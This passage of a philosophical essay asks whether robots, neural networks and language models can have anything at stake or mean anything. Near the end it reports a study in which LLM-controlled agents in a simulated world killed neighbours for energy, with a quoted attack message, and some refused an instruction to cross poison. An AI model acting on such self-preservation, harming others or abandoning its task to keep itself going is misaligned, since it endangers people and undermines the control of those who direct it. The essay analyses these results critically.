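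Di Paolo set the connections by artificial evolution, in which a program tests a population of robots and makes the next generation from altered copies of the best. A robot did well if it approached lights that appeared one after another in random places, and if it kept its neurons within their ranges. After many generations with the sensors in their normal positions, he swapped the left and right sensors.

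The robots could no longer approach the lights. In most cases this drove neurons out of their ranges, and the connections began to change. After failing for a long time, some robots began to approach the lights again. Robots also recovered from drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors, which they had never encountered during their evolution.

The rule for keeping a robot's neurons in range doesn't mention light. Froese and Ziemke explain that evolution happened to link staying in range with approaching lights. In the robots that recovered, moving away from lights pushed the neurons out of range, and they stayed out until the robot approached lights again. But another network could bring its neurons back into range while the robot went on avoiding every light. Researchers can make this less likely, but Froese and Ziemke think they can't rule it out as long as the ranges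 are set from outside the robot.

In 2000 Di Paolo called his results promising but preliminary and listed questions they left open. He returned to the robot in a 2003 paper on what he called organismically inspired robotics, and judged that even the best robots with bodies lacked "something fundamental". But he thought engineers could make progress without building a living robot, and suggested that a robot might acquire habits. A habit lasts only if the robot keeps repeating it, so it can maintain itself or die out even in a body that doesn't wear away.

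A habit that keeps itself going gives a robot something that can end, which the homeostat lacks, but it is less clear that the robot would lose anything if the habit ended. Nail-biting also keeps itself going, because each bite leaves a rough edge to bite next, yet the end of the habit is no loss to the person. So if a habit has a norm, the norm may belong to the habit rather than to the robot.

### Machines that need feeding

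A bacterium has a stake in its surroundings partly because it needs food, and a few robots need food too. They run on microbial fuel cells. Microbes in a chamber without oxygen break down organic matter and pass the electrons they release to an electrode. The electrons flow through the robot's circuits to a second electrode, where oxygen takes them up. The current is tiny, so the robot stores up charge and moves in short bursts.

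Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish and John Greenman in Bristol built a series of robots powered by microbial fuel cells. EcoBot-II, from the mid-2000s, ran on dead flies that people put into its eight cells. It crept towards light and sent temperature readings by radio. EcoBot-III (2010) had 48 smaller cells and something like a gut. For seven days it collected liquid food and water inside an arena, passed the food to its microbes and expelled the waste.

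EcoBot-III digests its own food, as Bateson's dog does and a gas furnace does not. But the food maintains only the robot's microbes, which use it to build more of themselves. The rest of the robot gets electricity but no material. Engineers made its pumps, electrodes and casing, and they also provided and stocked its arena. If the food runs out, the microbes may starve, but the machinery survives, and somebody can add fresh microbes a month later. The robot depends on its microbes as a human body depends on its cells, but our cells make the bones and blood vessels that keep them supplied, whereas the microbes don't make the machinery that supplies them.

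Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed extending a robot's needs to its own body. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) describes robots made of soft materials with sensors throughout. Most of what happens to a tough metal robot does not damage it. A soft one could tear or puncture, and would sense the damage over its whole surface. It would have to learn which sights and sounds come before harm, and regulate itself to stay within safe limits. Man and Damasio think that such a machine's actions would have consequences for the machine itself, which might give it an equivalent of feeling. They described the design but did not build the robot.

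With Hartmut Neven, they later tested part of the idea in neural networks without bodies. *Need is All You Need* (2022) describes networks that learn to recognise handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. Some kinds of image raise a network's learning rate when it takes them in, and others lower it, so the network has to recognise images correctly to keep its ability to learn in good condition. The researchers kept changing which label went with which kind of image. These networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

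That is a useful result about learning, but the researchers decided which images would help the network and which would harm it. A network whose learning rate falls to zero still exists, with all its connections intact, and a programmer can restore the rate. And the benefit may come simply from varying the learning rate, which engineers could do in other ways without giving the network anything like a need.

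*Robot metabolism* (Wyder et al., 2025), a Science Advances paper from a group at Columbia University, deals with the body instead. It describes bar-shaped modules called Truss Links. Each link has its own motors and battery, can lengthen and shorten, and attaches to other links with magnets at its ends. Single links crawled across the floor and joined into flat shapes, which then folded into three-dimensional ones. A tetrahedron made of six links added a seventh and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster downhill. These robots can also drop a broken link and pick up a replacement, including one from another robot.

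Wyder and colleagues say that a robot with a metabolism may receive only energy and material from outside, and may not depend on other machinery to assemble it. The material can be other robots or their parts. This condition is strict for a robot, but it defines metabolism broadly. A bacterium breaks down the sugar it takes in and builds different molecules from the pieces, whereas a Truss Link is already a finished machine when it joins the robot and is unchanged when it leaves. People made the links, charged them and controlled their movements, so people also decided when a robot should grow.

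### Two requirements for a robot with goals of its own

Froese and Ziemke set out what these machines would need in order to have a perspective of their own. First, a system must generate its own identity under at least one reasonable description. That is, its processes must keep producing and sustaining the system in conditions that would otherwise break it up. Second, it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to the limits of its viability, which is Di Paolo's adaptivity stated as a rule for engineers. They consider both requirements necessary for sense-making but don't claim that they are jointly sufficient.

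The second requirement has a weak form, in which the limits can come from a designer, and a strong form, in which they must follow from what the system does to keep itself in being. By these standards the machines compare as follows:

| Machine | Does it produce itself? | Does it regulate itself? | Where do its limits come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | No | Yes, by random search | Ashby's choice |
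| Di Paolo's robot | No | Yes, by changing connections | Di Paolo's choice |
| EcoBot-III | Only its microbes do | To a small degree, by feeding | Partly the microbes' needs |
| Need-based neural network | No | Yes, through its learning rate | The researchers' choice |
| Truss Link robots | They join finished parts | No, people steer them | No limits of their own |

The homeostat, Di Paolo's robot and the neural network meet the second requirement in its weak form. None of the machines meets the first requirement. The microbes in EcoBot-III do meet it, but that isn't enough, because their identity isn't the robot's.

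Froese and Ziemke base the first requirement on Jonas's contrast between a machine, which survives being switched off, and an organism, which doesn't. The contrast holds only under their normal operating conditions, where the organism is more precarious. A cell that stops its metabolism at 37°C soon falls apart, while a robot that stops at the same temperature is fine. But laboratories store *E. coli* at −80°C for years, with its metabolism practically at a standstill, and the cells grow again after thawing. They survive because freezing also stops the processes that would destroy them.

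Froese and Ziemke call the first requirement the hard problem of enactive AI, because it seems to rule out both of the usual ways to make a robot. An engineer who specifies the robot has given it its identity. Artificial evolution has the same problem, because someone has to define what counts as an individual before the program can select among them. They conclude that engineers should have no direct influence on the agent, and should instead design surroundings in which an agent forms by itself and then behaves as the engineers hope.

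This goes further than Froese and Ziemke's theory requires. They stress elsewhere that one can tell whether a system is autopoietic from the kind of system it is, regardless of its origin. A bacterium that chemists built would produce itself from then on, just like the one that lightning assembled. A designer's influence matters if it continues, as when somebody replaces the robot's worn parts, or if it leaves the robot with parts that never depend on the robot's activity. As a matter of engineering, though, Froese and Ziemke may well be right that self-producing systems are easier to grow than to specify.

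### A robot that orders its own spare parts

Perhaps ordinary engineering can satisfy the first requirement. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues for this in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, in reply to people who doubt that AI could be conscious because it doesn't produce itself. He imagines a solar-powered robot that walks towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in a leg, it orders a new part, scans it on arrival, and either installs it or rejects it as incompatible. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the others until a replacement arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks, and it replaces the damaged sections. Schwitzgebel adds that if a proper organism should also repel intruders, we could give the robot some to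 repel by sending it convincing fake parts that would ruin it.

He thinks this robot could in principle be built with standard methods and would be minimally autopoietic. Its parts depend on each other, since the legs carry the robot to the light, the light powers the arms, and the arms replace the legs. A thermostat's parts don't maintain each other in this way, and the Truss Link robots did much less to maintain themselves.

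An obvious objection is that a factory makes the robot's parts. Schwitzgebel replies that people can't make their own vitamins or some of their amino acids either, and sometimes have them delivered. He adds that the leg could arrive in three pieces for the robot to join. But a person turns the amino acids they eat into muscle and enzymes, while the robot receives the equivalent of a finished muscle, whole or in three pieces. This is a difference of degree, since some parasitic bacteria also take most of their building materials ready-made from a host, though they still build their own proteins. If we count the factory and the delivery company as parts of the system, the system does make its own components, but it then also includes the people who work there, and the self-producing system is no longer the robot.

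Schwitzgebel also considers whether autopoiesis has to be continuous. A cell is always rebuilding itself, while his robot replaces parts only when they break and may go for months without doing so. He sees no reason to exclude occasional replacement, but for anyone who disagrees he describes a robot in an acidic environment that constantly eats away its shell. The robot constantly recoats the shell with lacquer from a refillable bag.

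He seems right about timing. A cell replaces some proteins within minutes and keeps others for days, and no particular speed marks where self-production begins. An enactivist has more reason to insist on precariousness. The robot with the electromagnets collapses without power, but its modules stay intact and someone could recharge and reassemble them, whereas the parts of a dead cell decay. The acid bath makes the robot more like a cell, because its shell now depends on the robot's activity. But somebody has to refill the bag, and the processors and motors don't depend on that activity unless they too would soon fail without constant upkeep.

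Schwitzgebel's general conclusion is stronger than his example. He notes that autopoiesis is a functional concept, and that Maturana and Varela themselves said an organisation doesn't specify the properties of its components. Their definition doesn't rule out a robot that smelts its own metal and makes its own processors. A commenter on his post worries that a cell's function is to maintain cells, so a machine that maintained machines would have a different function. The commenter replies that such a machine would still be maintaining itself, in a different way, and that answers the worry as far as the definition is concerned.

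Schwitzgebel even suggests that his desktop computer may qualify, since it monitors itself for errors, updates its software, blocks viruses and sometimes prompts him to install new hardware. Most people will feel that nothing is at stake for the computer, and probably not for the robot either. An enactivist will take this as a sign that the definition needs stricter conditions. But it could equally be evidence that self-maintenance, however complete, doesn't make anything matter to a system, as Villalobos and Ward's objection about the candle flame would suggest.

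### Could meaning make any difference?

An adaptive system, whether a bacterium or a robot, has to evaluate how it is doing. In *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands ask how it could do this. If the evaluation is a physical change inside the system, then on the enactive view something must evaluate that change too, and so on without end. If the evaluation comes from some kind of experience, we need to explain where that experience comes from. And if blind mechanisms do all the monitoring, they ask what is left for a mind to be.

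The regress is less serious than it sounds, because a sensor that compares the thickness of the lacquer with a minimum doesn't need a second sensor to interpret the result if the result switches on the pump. An enactivist can say that this comparison *is* the evaluation in a system whose existence depends on it. But that doesn't answer the last question, since the sensor and the pump would do exactly the same in a system with nothing at stake.

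Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, turn this into an objection to the enactive theory as a whole, although they accept much of that theory. They agree that things are meaningful to living beings because living beings are precarious, adaptive and self-producing, and they doubt that deep neural networks or robots with bodies have solved the problem for machines. Their worry is that meaning doesn't seem to do anything, even in organisms. The reasoning is close to an argument that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim made about minds in general:

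1. Earlier physical states are enough to determine everything an organism's body does.
2. The meaning of sugar to a bacterium is something over and above those physical states.
3. So the bacterium would behave in exactly the same way if the sugar meant nothing to it.

In the chemotaxis pathway, each step from the receptor to the motor follows from the one before, and none depends on whether the attractant is good for the cell. If all behaviour works this way, lacking meaning would not affect what a robot does.

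Froese and Taguchi respond by giving up the first premise. They propose that nature isn't fully determined at the scale of living things, which would leave room for meaning to influence what happens. They think this step is necessary but not enough by itself, and a reviewer of *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* agrees in a report the journal published.

Indeterminacy in physics would not be enough to let meaning affect behaviour without contradicting physical predictions. If physics gives a cell a 50% chance of tumbling in any given second and meaning raises it to 55%, the cell will tumble about 5,500 times in 10,000 seconds instead of 5,000. That difference is ten times larger than chance normally produces, so biologists could show that the physical theory gives the wrong probabilities. Meaning could instead leave the total at 5,000 and affect only which seconds contain the tumbles.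 If the tumbles then matched the cell's needs better than physics predicts, that would also be detectable, and if they didn't, meaning would have done nothing useful. Froese seems willing to accept a testable consequence. In his later irruption theory (2023), an agent's motives show up in the body as increased unpredictability. But ordinary noise also increases unpredictability, so an experimenter would need a way to tell motives from noise.

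The reviewer agrees that the step is necessary, but this is more doubtful, because one could reject the second premise instead. If sugar's meaning to the bacterium is simply the part it plays in keeping the cell alive, then meaning is a physical fact about the whole cell and has many effects. A cell whose sugar stopped playing that part would run out of energy and stop swimming. This is compatible with the step-by-step account of the pathway, just as a bridge's strength is compatible with an account of its bolts.

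Dretske gives meaning a causal role in another way, by distinguishing what triggers a movement from what explains why the system has the connections it has. A falling temperature triggers the furnace, but the electrician's work explains why it triggers the furnace and not the doorbell. In an animal that learns, a state's connection with food can explain why the state came to control the animal's movements, even though chemistry alone triggers each movement. For *E. coli*'s receptors, the corresponding explanation is natural selection. This account lets meaning affect behaviour, but it relies on history, which Varela's account of the cell was supposed to avoid.

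Neither answer requires physics to be indeterministic, and indeterminism would not give a stake to a machine that lacked one. If radioactive decay, detected by a Geiger counter, selected each new setting of the homeostat's switches, nothing in the past would determine which setting came next. The machine would still change settings until its magnets stayed within the limits that Ashby had chosen.

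## Large language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, continues a text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. It uses the vectors of the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example "Elephants don't play", which ChatGPT continues with "chess".

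### Differences in use and in training

A model in use registers differences between tokens. For example, "chess" is a likely next word after "Grandmasters often play" but an unlikely one after "Violinists often play". These differences affect only the text that follows. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns vectors into probabilities, stay the same throughout the conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes. *E. coli* stores a record of the last few seconds in the methyl groups on its receptors, whereas the model depends on having its own text fed back to it.

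Training registers a different kind of difference, between what the model predicted and what actually came next. Engineers give the model part of a text and measure its error:

$$L = -\log_2 p.$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If it gave "chess" a 2% chance, the error is 5.6 bits, and if it gave "chess" a 50% chance, the error is 1 bit. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how the error depends on each weight *w*, and the training program changes the weight slightly:

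$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. To train GPT-3, a model from 2020, OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens. In later stages of training, people or other programs usually score whole answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

So training changes the model itself, and the changes last. But suppose a programmer leaves out the minus sign in the second formula. Each step now makes the correct token less likely, and the model soon produces gibberish. The computers still run as well as before. As with the thermostat wired backwards, this seems to be a fault only for the people who wanted something useful.

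### What keeps a model running

If a fault sent every user's question to somebody else's conversation for a week, the users would get useless answers, but the model's weights and chips would be undamaged. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, the model's information about its users' questions therefore has no value for its survival. The result changes if we run the test over a year and count staying in service as survival, because a company will withdraw a product that nobody can use. But manufacturers also discontinue thermostats that don't switch on the heating, and that doesn't make the cold mean anything to the thermostats already installed.

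The thing that would have to survive is also hard to identify. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish the text that the model processes, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, and the hardware, which works in the same way whatever the operations are for. The text grows during the conversation, but it doesn't maintain the weights that specify the operations. Those weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. The hardware does wear out, but better predictions don't slow the wear, and people supply the electricity and the spare parts. The text, operations and hardware don't maintain one another as a cell's enzymes and membrane do.

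### Agents with notes and tools

Engineers turn a model into an agent by adding software around it. The agent can keep notes between sessions, write and follow a plan, check its own work, use a web browser, run code, and pass jobs to other agents. Some agents can work for long periods without human intervention.

Mistakes add up over a long task. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that is 98% accurate and still ends up putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a recipe has 50 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and nobody corrects the failures, the whole recipe succeeds only 36% of the time. An agent that tests each result and repeats the failed steps can succeed much more often.

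Unlike a plain chatbot, such an agent can write a note on Monday that affects what it does on Friday, so differences it meets in use can have lasting effects without any training. It also brings about much of its own input by choosing which page to open or which program to run. But people give it its task and pay for its electricity.

We could remove part of that dependence. Suppose an agent does paid work and uses the money to rent the computers it runs on, much as Schwitzgebel's robot orders its own spare parts. Whether it keeps running now depends on what it does. But if it runs out of money, its weights and notes can remain on a disk, and anyone who pays the bill can restart it at the word where it stopped. Some bacteria can also survive a long pause, frozen or as dormant spores, but an active cell that stops repairing itself soon falls apart. The agent doesn't have to repair its own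 files. An agent that also had to renew its own storage and chips would be closer to a bacterium, but Villalobos and Ward could still ask why depending on something should make that thing matter.

### The enactive case against meaning in models

In 2009, Barandiaran, who helped design the simulated cell that swims without receptors, and other researchers set out three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual, it must have norms that come from what it needs to survive, and it must, at least much of the time, be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. Their standard example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient.

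Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions. Models don't make or maintain themselves, and their standards of success come from an error formula that people chose. Models only partly meet the third condition. By itself a model just responds to a prompt, although its output becomes part of its next input. The additions that turn it into an agent make it more of a source of what happens. Barandiaran and Almendros call a model a "library-that-talks". In their view its aboutness is derived twice over, since the model gets it from text, which is about things only because of its writers. When a model works from its own written reasoning, they describe a third order of derivation.

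Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They say that a model never detects its own mistakes unless prompted, although it can often find them when asked. But models trained to reason at length now often correct themselves halfway through an answer. A spell-checker also finds errors without being asked, and nobody thinks the errors matter to it, so this doesn't refute the main argument, which is about where the standard comes from.

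The more serious difficulty is that their argument, like Varela's, depends on self-maintenance making things matter to the bacterium. Without that step, the comparison doesn't show what the model is missing. They also accept that norms can arise without metabolism. A philosopher who struggles to write a good paper isn't doing it to stay alive, and they explain her standards by a network of habits that sustain one another. If habits can supply norms, a model's lack of metabolism doesn't rule out its having norms.

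Their argument also cannot simply rely on the Chinese room. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that a person working 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years to do GPT-3's arithmetic by hand for a prompt and answer totalling 2,000 tokens. They warn that intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not hold at that scale. Searle could answer that the man is still only following rules, however long the rulebook, but the calculation is a good reason not to rely on intuitions about the room.

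*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) places the gap between algorithms and organisms earlier, before any reasoning starts. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but an organism first has to work out what is relevant in an undefined situation. The paper attributes this ability to all organisms, including bacteria, and traces it to the way living things produce themselves. In the abstract of a talk, Jaeger says the process is "not amenable to algorithmic solutions" and that being alive means generating one's own meaning.

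But a model does something similar when it turns a vague request into a definite task, as it often does. Jaeger can reply that the model gets its sense of what is relevant from the people who wrote its training text. However, an individual *E. coli* cell doesn't work out for itself that serine is worth following either. Natural selection settled that, and two short equations describe quite well how the cell's pathway compares two concentrations. If the cell's inherited wiring counts as finding relevance, we need a reason why the model's trained wiring doesn't. The reason would presumably be that things can be relevant only to something that has a stake, and this again depends on the claim that survival is a norm.

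The neuroscientist Anil Seth also connects mind with life, but his subject is consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Even if Seth is right, a model that feels nothing could still have states that are about things in their own right, unless Searle is also right that this requires consciousness.

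### Can training give a state its meaning?

Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese, because every definition leads to more Chinese words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to ask how the symbols in a computer could be about anything outside it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about the vectors in a language model. They think a model trained only on text can have states that are about the world without an interpreter giving them that meaning. They don't claim that the model understands anything or has a mind.

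In one experiment, researchers showed GPT-3 some colour words with the numbers that computers use for those colours, and it then did well at giving the numbers for other colour words. The relations among its vectors for colour words evidently resemble the relations among colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this resemblance isn't enough to make the vectors about colours, because it is too easy to find some correspondence between two sets of things. For example, seven books on a shelf correspond in order to the days of the week without being about the week.

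They therefore add two conditions, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version, takes from the selected-function theories of meaning:

- A state must carry information about something in the world. The link can be indirect, as it is when people learn about quarks from books.
- The state must have been selected because it carried that information.

The simplest way to meet the second condition is training on people's ratings. If raters reward true answers, a state that helps the model answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia survives training because it tracks a fact about Australia. The state can then be in error for the same reason that a frog's signal is in error when a pellet causes it.

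The best objection is that a model's training selects for text that satisfies human raters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, points out that a frog goes hungry when its signal misfires, so the animal that has the state also suffers from its mistakes. The raters have dealt with the world, but the model receives only their scores. Suppose all the raters believe Sydney is Australia's capital. Training will favour "Sydney", and the state that produces it will have done exactly what got it selected. When the raters are right, tracking the truth and tracking their opinions give the same answer, so we can't tell from the training history which is the state's function. This is another version of the disjunction problem.

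The objection is weaker where no rater's opinion decides the score. If a model is scored on whether the program it writes passes its tests, a false belief shared by raters won't change the result. In their later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention robots whose training combines images, language and movement, so that some internal states last because they help the robot bring about a result in the physical world.

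They argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in some cases. Researchers have trained small models only to predict legal moves in a board game, and found internal states that track the position on the board. Changing those states changed the models' moves too. A state that records a black piece where there is a white one seems to be wrong without anyone having to rate anything. But the list of moves completely determines the position of the pieces, whereas a list of sentences about the weather doesn't determine the weather, so it isn't clear how far the result extends beyond games.

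Giving a language model a camera wouldn't settle whether differences mean anything to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would learn from sights and movements as well as words, but all of them would come from other people's interactions with the world. Cojocariu agrees that extra kinds of data make no difference in themselves, and thinks live contact with the world is what matters. If settlers took a language model to Mars, it might still recommend a walk outside for fresh air, because a change in its surroundings changes nothing in the model.

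That example doesn't quite show what Cojocariu wants it to. If a frog moves to a laboratory where every small dark thing is a pellet, its signal is still about flies. The signal is just always wrong, and we can call it wrong only because it has kept its old meaning. Similarly, the model's states could still be about air even if it gives bad advice on Mars. The example does show that the model has no current contact with Mars, but a settler could partly fix that by typing a sentence about the atmosphere.

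A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary might ask whether an ordinary industrial controller has intrinsic meaning too, since engineers also adjust it until its internal states guide it successfully. The same question applies to a thermostat, whose makers chose the metal strip because it bends with temperature. In both cases, people decide what counts as success. If that makes the meaning derived, then training can give a model only derived meaning.

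But people can set the standard for an animal too. Psychologists have rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at photographs that contain trees. The experimenters chose trees, but it would be odd to conclude that the pigeon's brain states are about trees only for the experimenters. One could object that the pigeon needed the food, whereas the model needs nothing. That is a difference in what matters to them, but it makes a difference to aboutness only if a state can't be about trees unless something is at stake for whoever has it, and a selected-function theorist has no reason to accept that. The theorist does need a principled way to distinguish the model from the thermostat. The most likely candidate is that training finds states nobody specified, while an engineer chooses the thermostat's metal strip, but this may be only a difference of degree.

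Even if models have states with content, we can't assume that the content matches ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training may lead a model to group things in ways that no human concept does. They also ask whether the content in an agent with notes and tools belongs to the model, one of its parts, or the whole arrangement over time. A note reading "the bridge is closed" might help the agent as a whole even though training never selected that note for anything.

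### Words that already mean something

The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he shared it with people who could tell them apart. A model's words may refer in a similar way, since its use of "elm" can be traced back through the training text to people who have seen the trees. An ant's trail in the sand that happened to spell "elm" would have no such history.

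*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues against this kind of view. It starts from the fact that the same words can mean different things on different occasions. If a friend writes "I'll be at the bank", whether she means the riverbank or the building depends on what she has in mind. According to the paper, speakers' intentions and other attitudes always determine what words mean, and models have no such attitudes, so their output means nothing.

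That conclusion seems too strong. There is little doubt what "The bank refused the loan" means, whoever or whatever produced it, and we could say that an ambiguous sentence has two possible meanings rather than none. But inheritance doesn't give a model more than an encyclopedia has, since the entry on elms also owes its meaning to people who know the trees. Putnam, unlike the entry, could intend to use the word as botanists do and could go and ask one. A model can also consult a botany website, so the comparison depends on whether it has intentions, and inheriting words doesn't show that it does.

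Dennett's position makes the question easier, because on his view there is no special unborrowed meaning for a model to lack. If saying that an agent believes the bridge is closed helps us predict its route, we have as good a reason to say it as we would about a person. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a related view, which they reject. On that view, a model can read a forecast of rain and advise taking an umbrella without having touched the rain, just as a person can read the forecast and take one.

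The weak point of this approach is empirical. We can predict what a person will do from a few beliefs and desires because these are fairly stable. Someone who is afraid of dying is still afraid if you describe the situation a little differently. If a model's apparent fear depends on the wording, saying that it wants to live won't help us predict much, and Dennett would have less reason to say it.

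### Do agents in a simulation try to stay alive?

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models controlled agents in a simulated world. The world was a grid of 30 × 30 squares, based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay where it was, and gained 50 by reaching a square with food. It could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy. At each step, the model received a list of what was nearby, the agent's energy level and its notes from the last three steps.

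The agents were not instructed to survive, but they were told that an agent whose energy fell below zero would die and be removed from the world.

In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test with one extra sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. In another test, the model was told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The way was sometimes safe and sometimes led through poison, with a warning that an agent that stepped in it would soon die. The table shows how often agents attacked and how often they followed the instruction to get the treasure.

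| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Complied, safe route | Complied, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
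| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

GPT-4o sometimes gave a reason for attacking. One agent sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami call this the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in such agents, though they also leave open whether the behaviour is real goal formation or sophisticated pattern matching. The numbers support a weaker claim. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and in one of six with it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

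The results also don't fit a single drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but walked into the poison every time. GPT-4.1 never attacked and always went into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave its energy away.

Refusing to cross the poison isn't clear evidence of self-preservation either. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also have a reason to stop, since it can't collect the treasure if it dies. The three models that always complied got 6.7 squares north on average, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them on the way. Why an agent gave up may matter little to someone relying on it, but it does matter for judging whether survival means anything to the agent.

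The need is hard to attribute to the model. When an agent dies, the simulation stops prompting the model for that agent's moves, and the model's weights don't change. The same model apparently controlled both agents in each pair, so when a GPT-4o agent "survived" by killing its neighbour, GPT-4o was controlling the neighbour too.

The simulated character is a better candidate. Within the simulation, it depends on energy as Sowinski and colleagues' forager depends on fuel. A character with 20 units of energy lasts about 20 steps if it stays still, and killing a neighbour with the same amount might give it another 20. If we scrambled its information about where food was, it would usually die sooner, so it has semantic information by the standard used for the forager. But Masumori and Ikegami wrote the rule that removes it when its energy reaches zero, and changing one line of code would let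 it survive without food. If depending on energy in this way gives the character a real stake, then Varela's simulated membrane has one too.

One agent also shows a small sign of something like a habit. Masumori and Ikegami print the notes of an agent that is surrounded by food and has 343 units of energy. Two of its last three notes begin "Continuing strategic environmental assessment" and go on in nearly the same words. The model reads the notes, writes another in the same style and has the agent stay where it is. This pattern keeps itself going, because each note makes the next one likely, but it is hard to see what the agent would lose if the pattern stopped.

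Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the training text. People write constantly about finding food, avoiding danger and protecting themselves, and a model that learns to predict their writing also learns how someone in danger would reason. That would explain why different models behave so differently, since later training can favour generosity or obedience. It would also explain why calling the situation a game might change the outcome, since characters in stories who kill to survive have different reasons from players who kill in games. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", so the word "kill" wasn't responsible. They could go further by removing the words "energy" and "die" and telling the model only that a counter was falling and that its turns would end when the counter reached zero.

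An experimenter could also make the energy level reported in the prompt differ from the agent's real level. If the prompt reports falling energy while the real level stays high, the model can respond only to the report, because it has no other access to the agent's energy. If the real level falls and the prompt doesn't show it, the agent will carry on until it disappears. *Azospirillum*, which responds to its own energy supply, would do better in both cases. *E. coli* can also be misled, since it swims towards methyl-aspartate, which it can't eat. But it probably has the receptor responsible because following aspartate helped its ancestors to live. A language model learned to write about hunger from people who needed food, although the computers it ran on needed only electricity.
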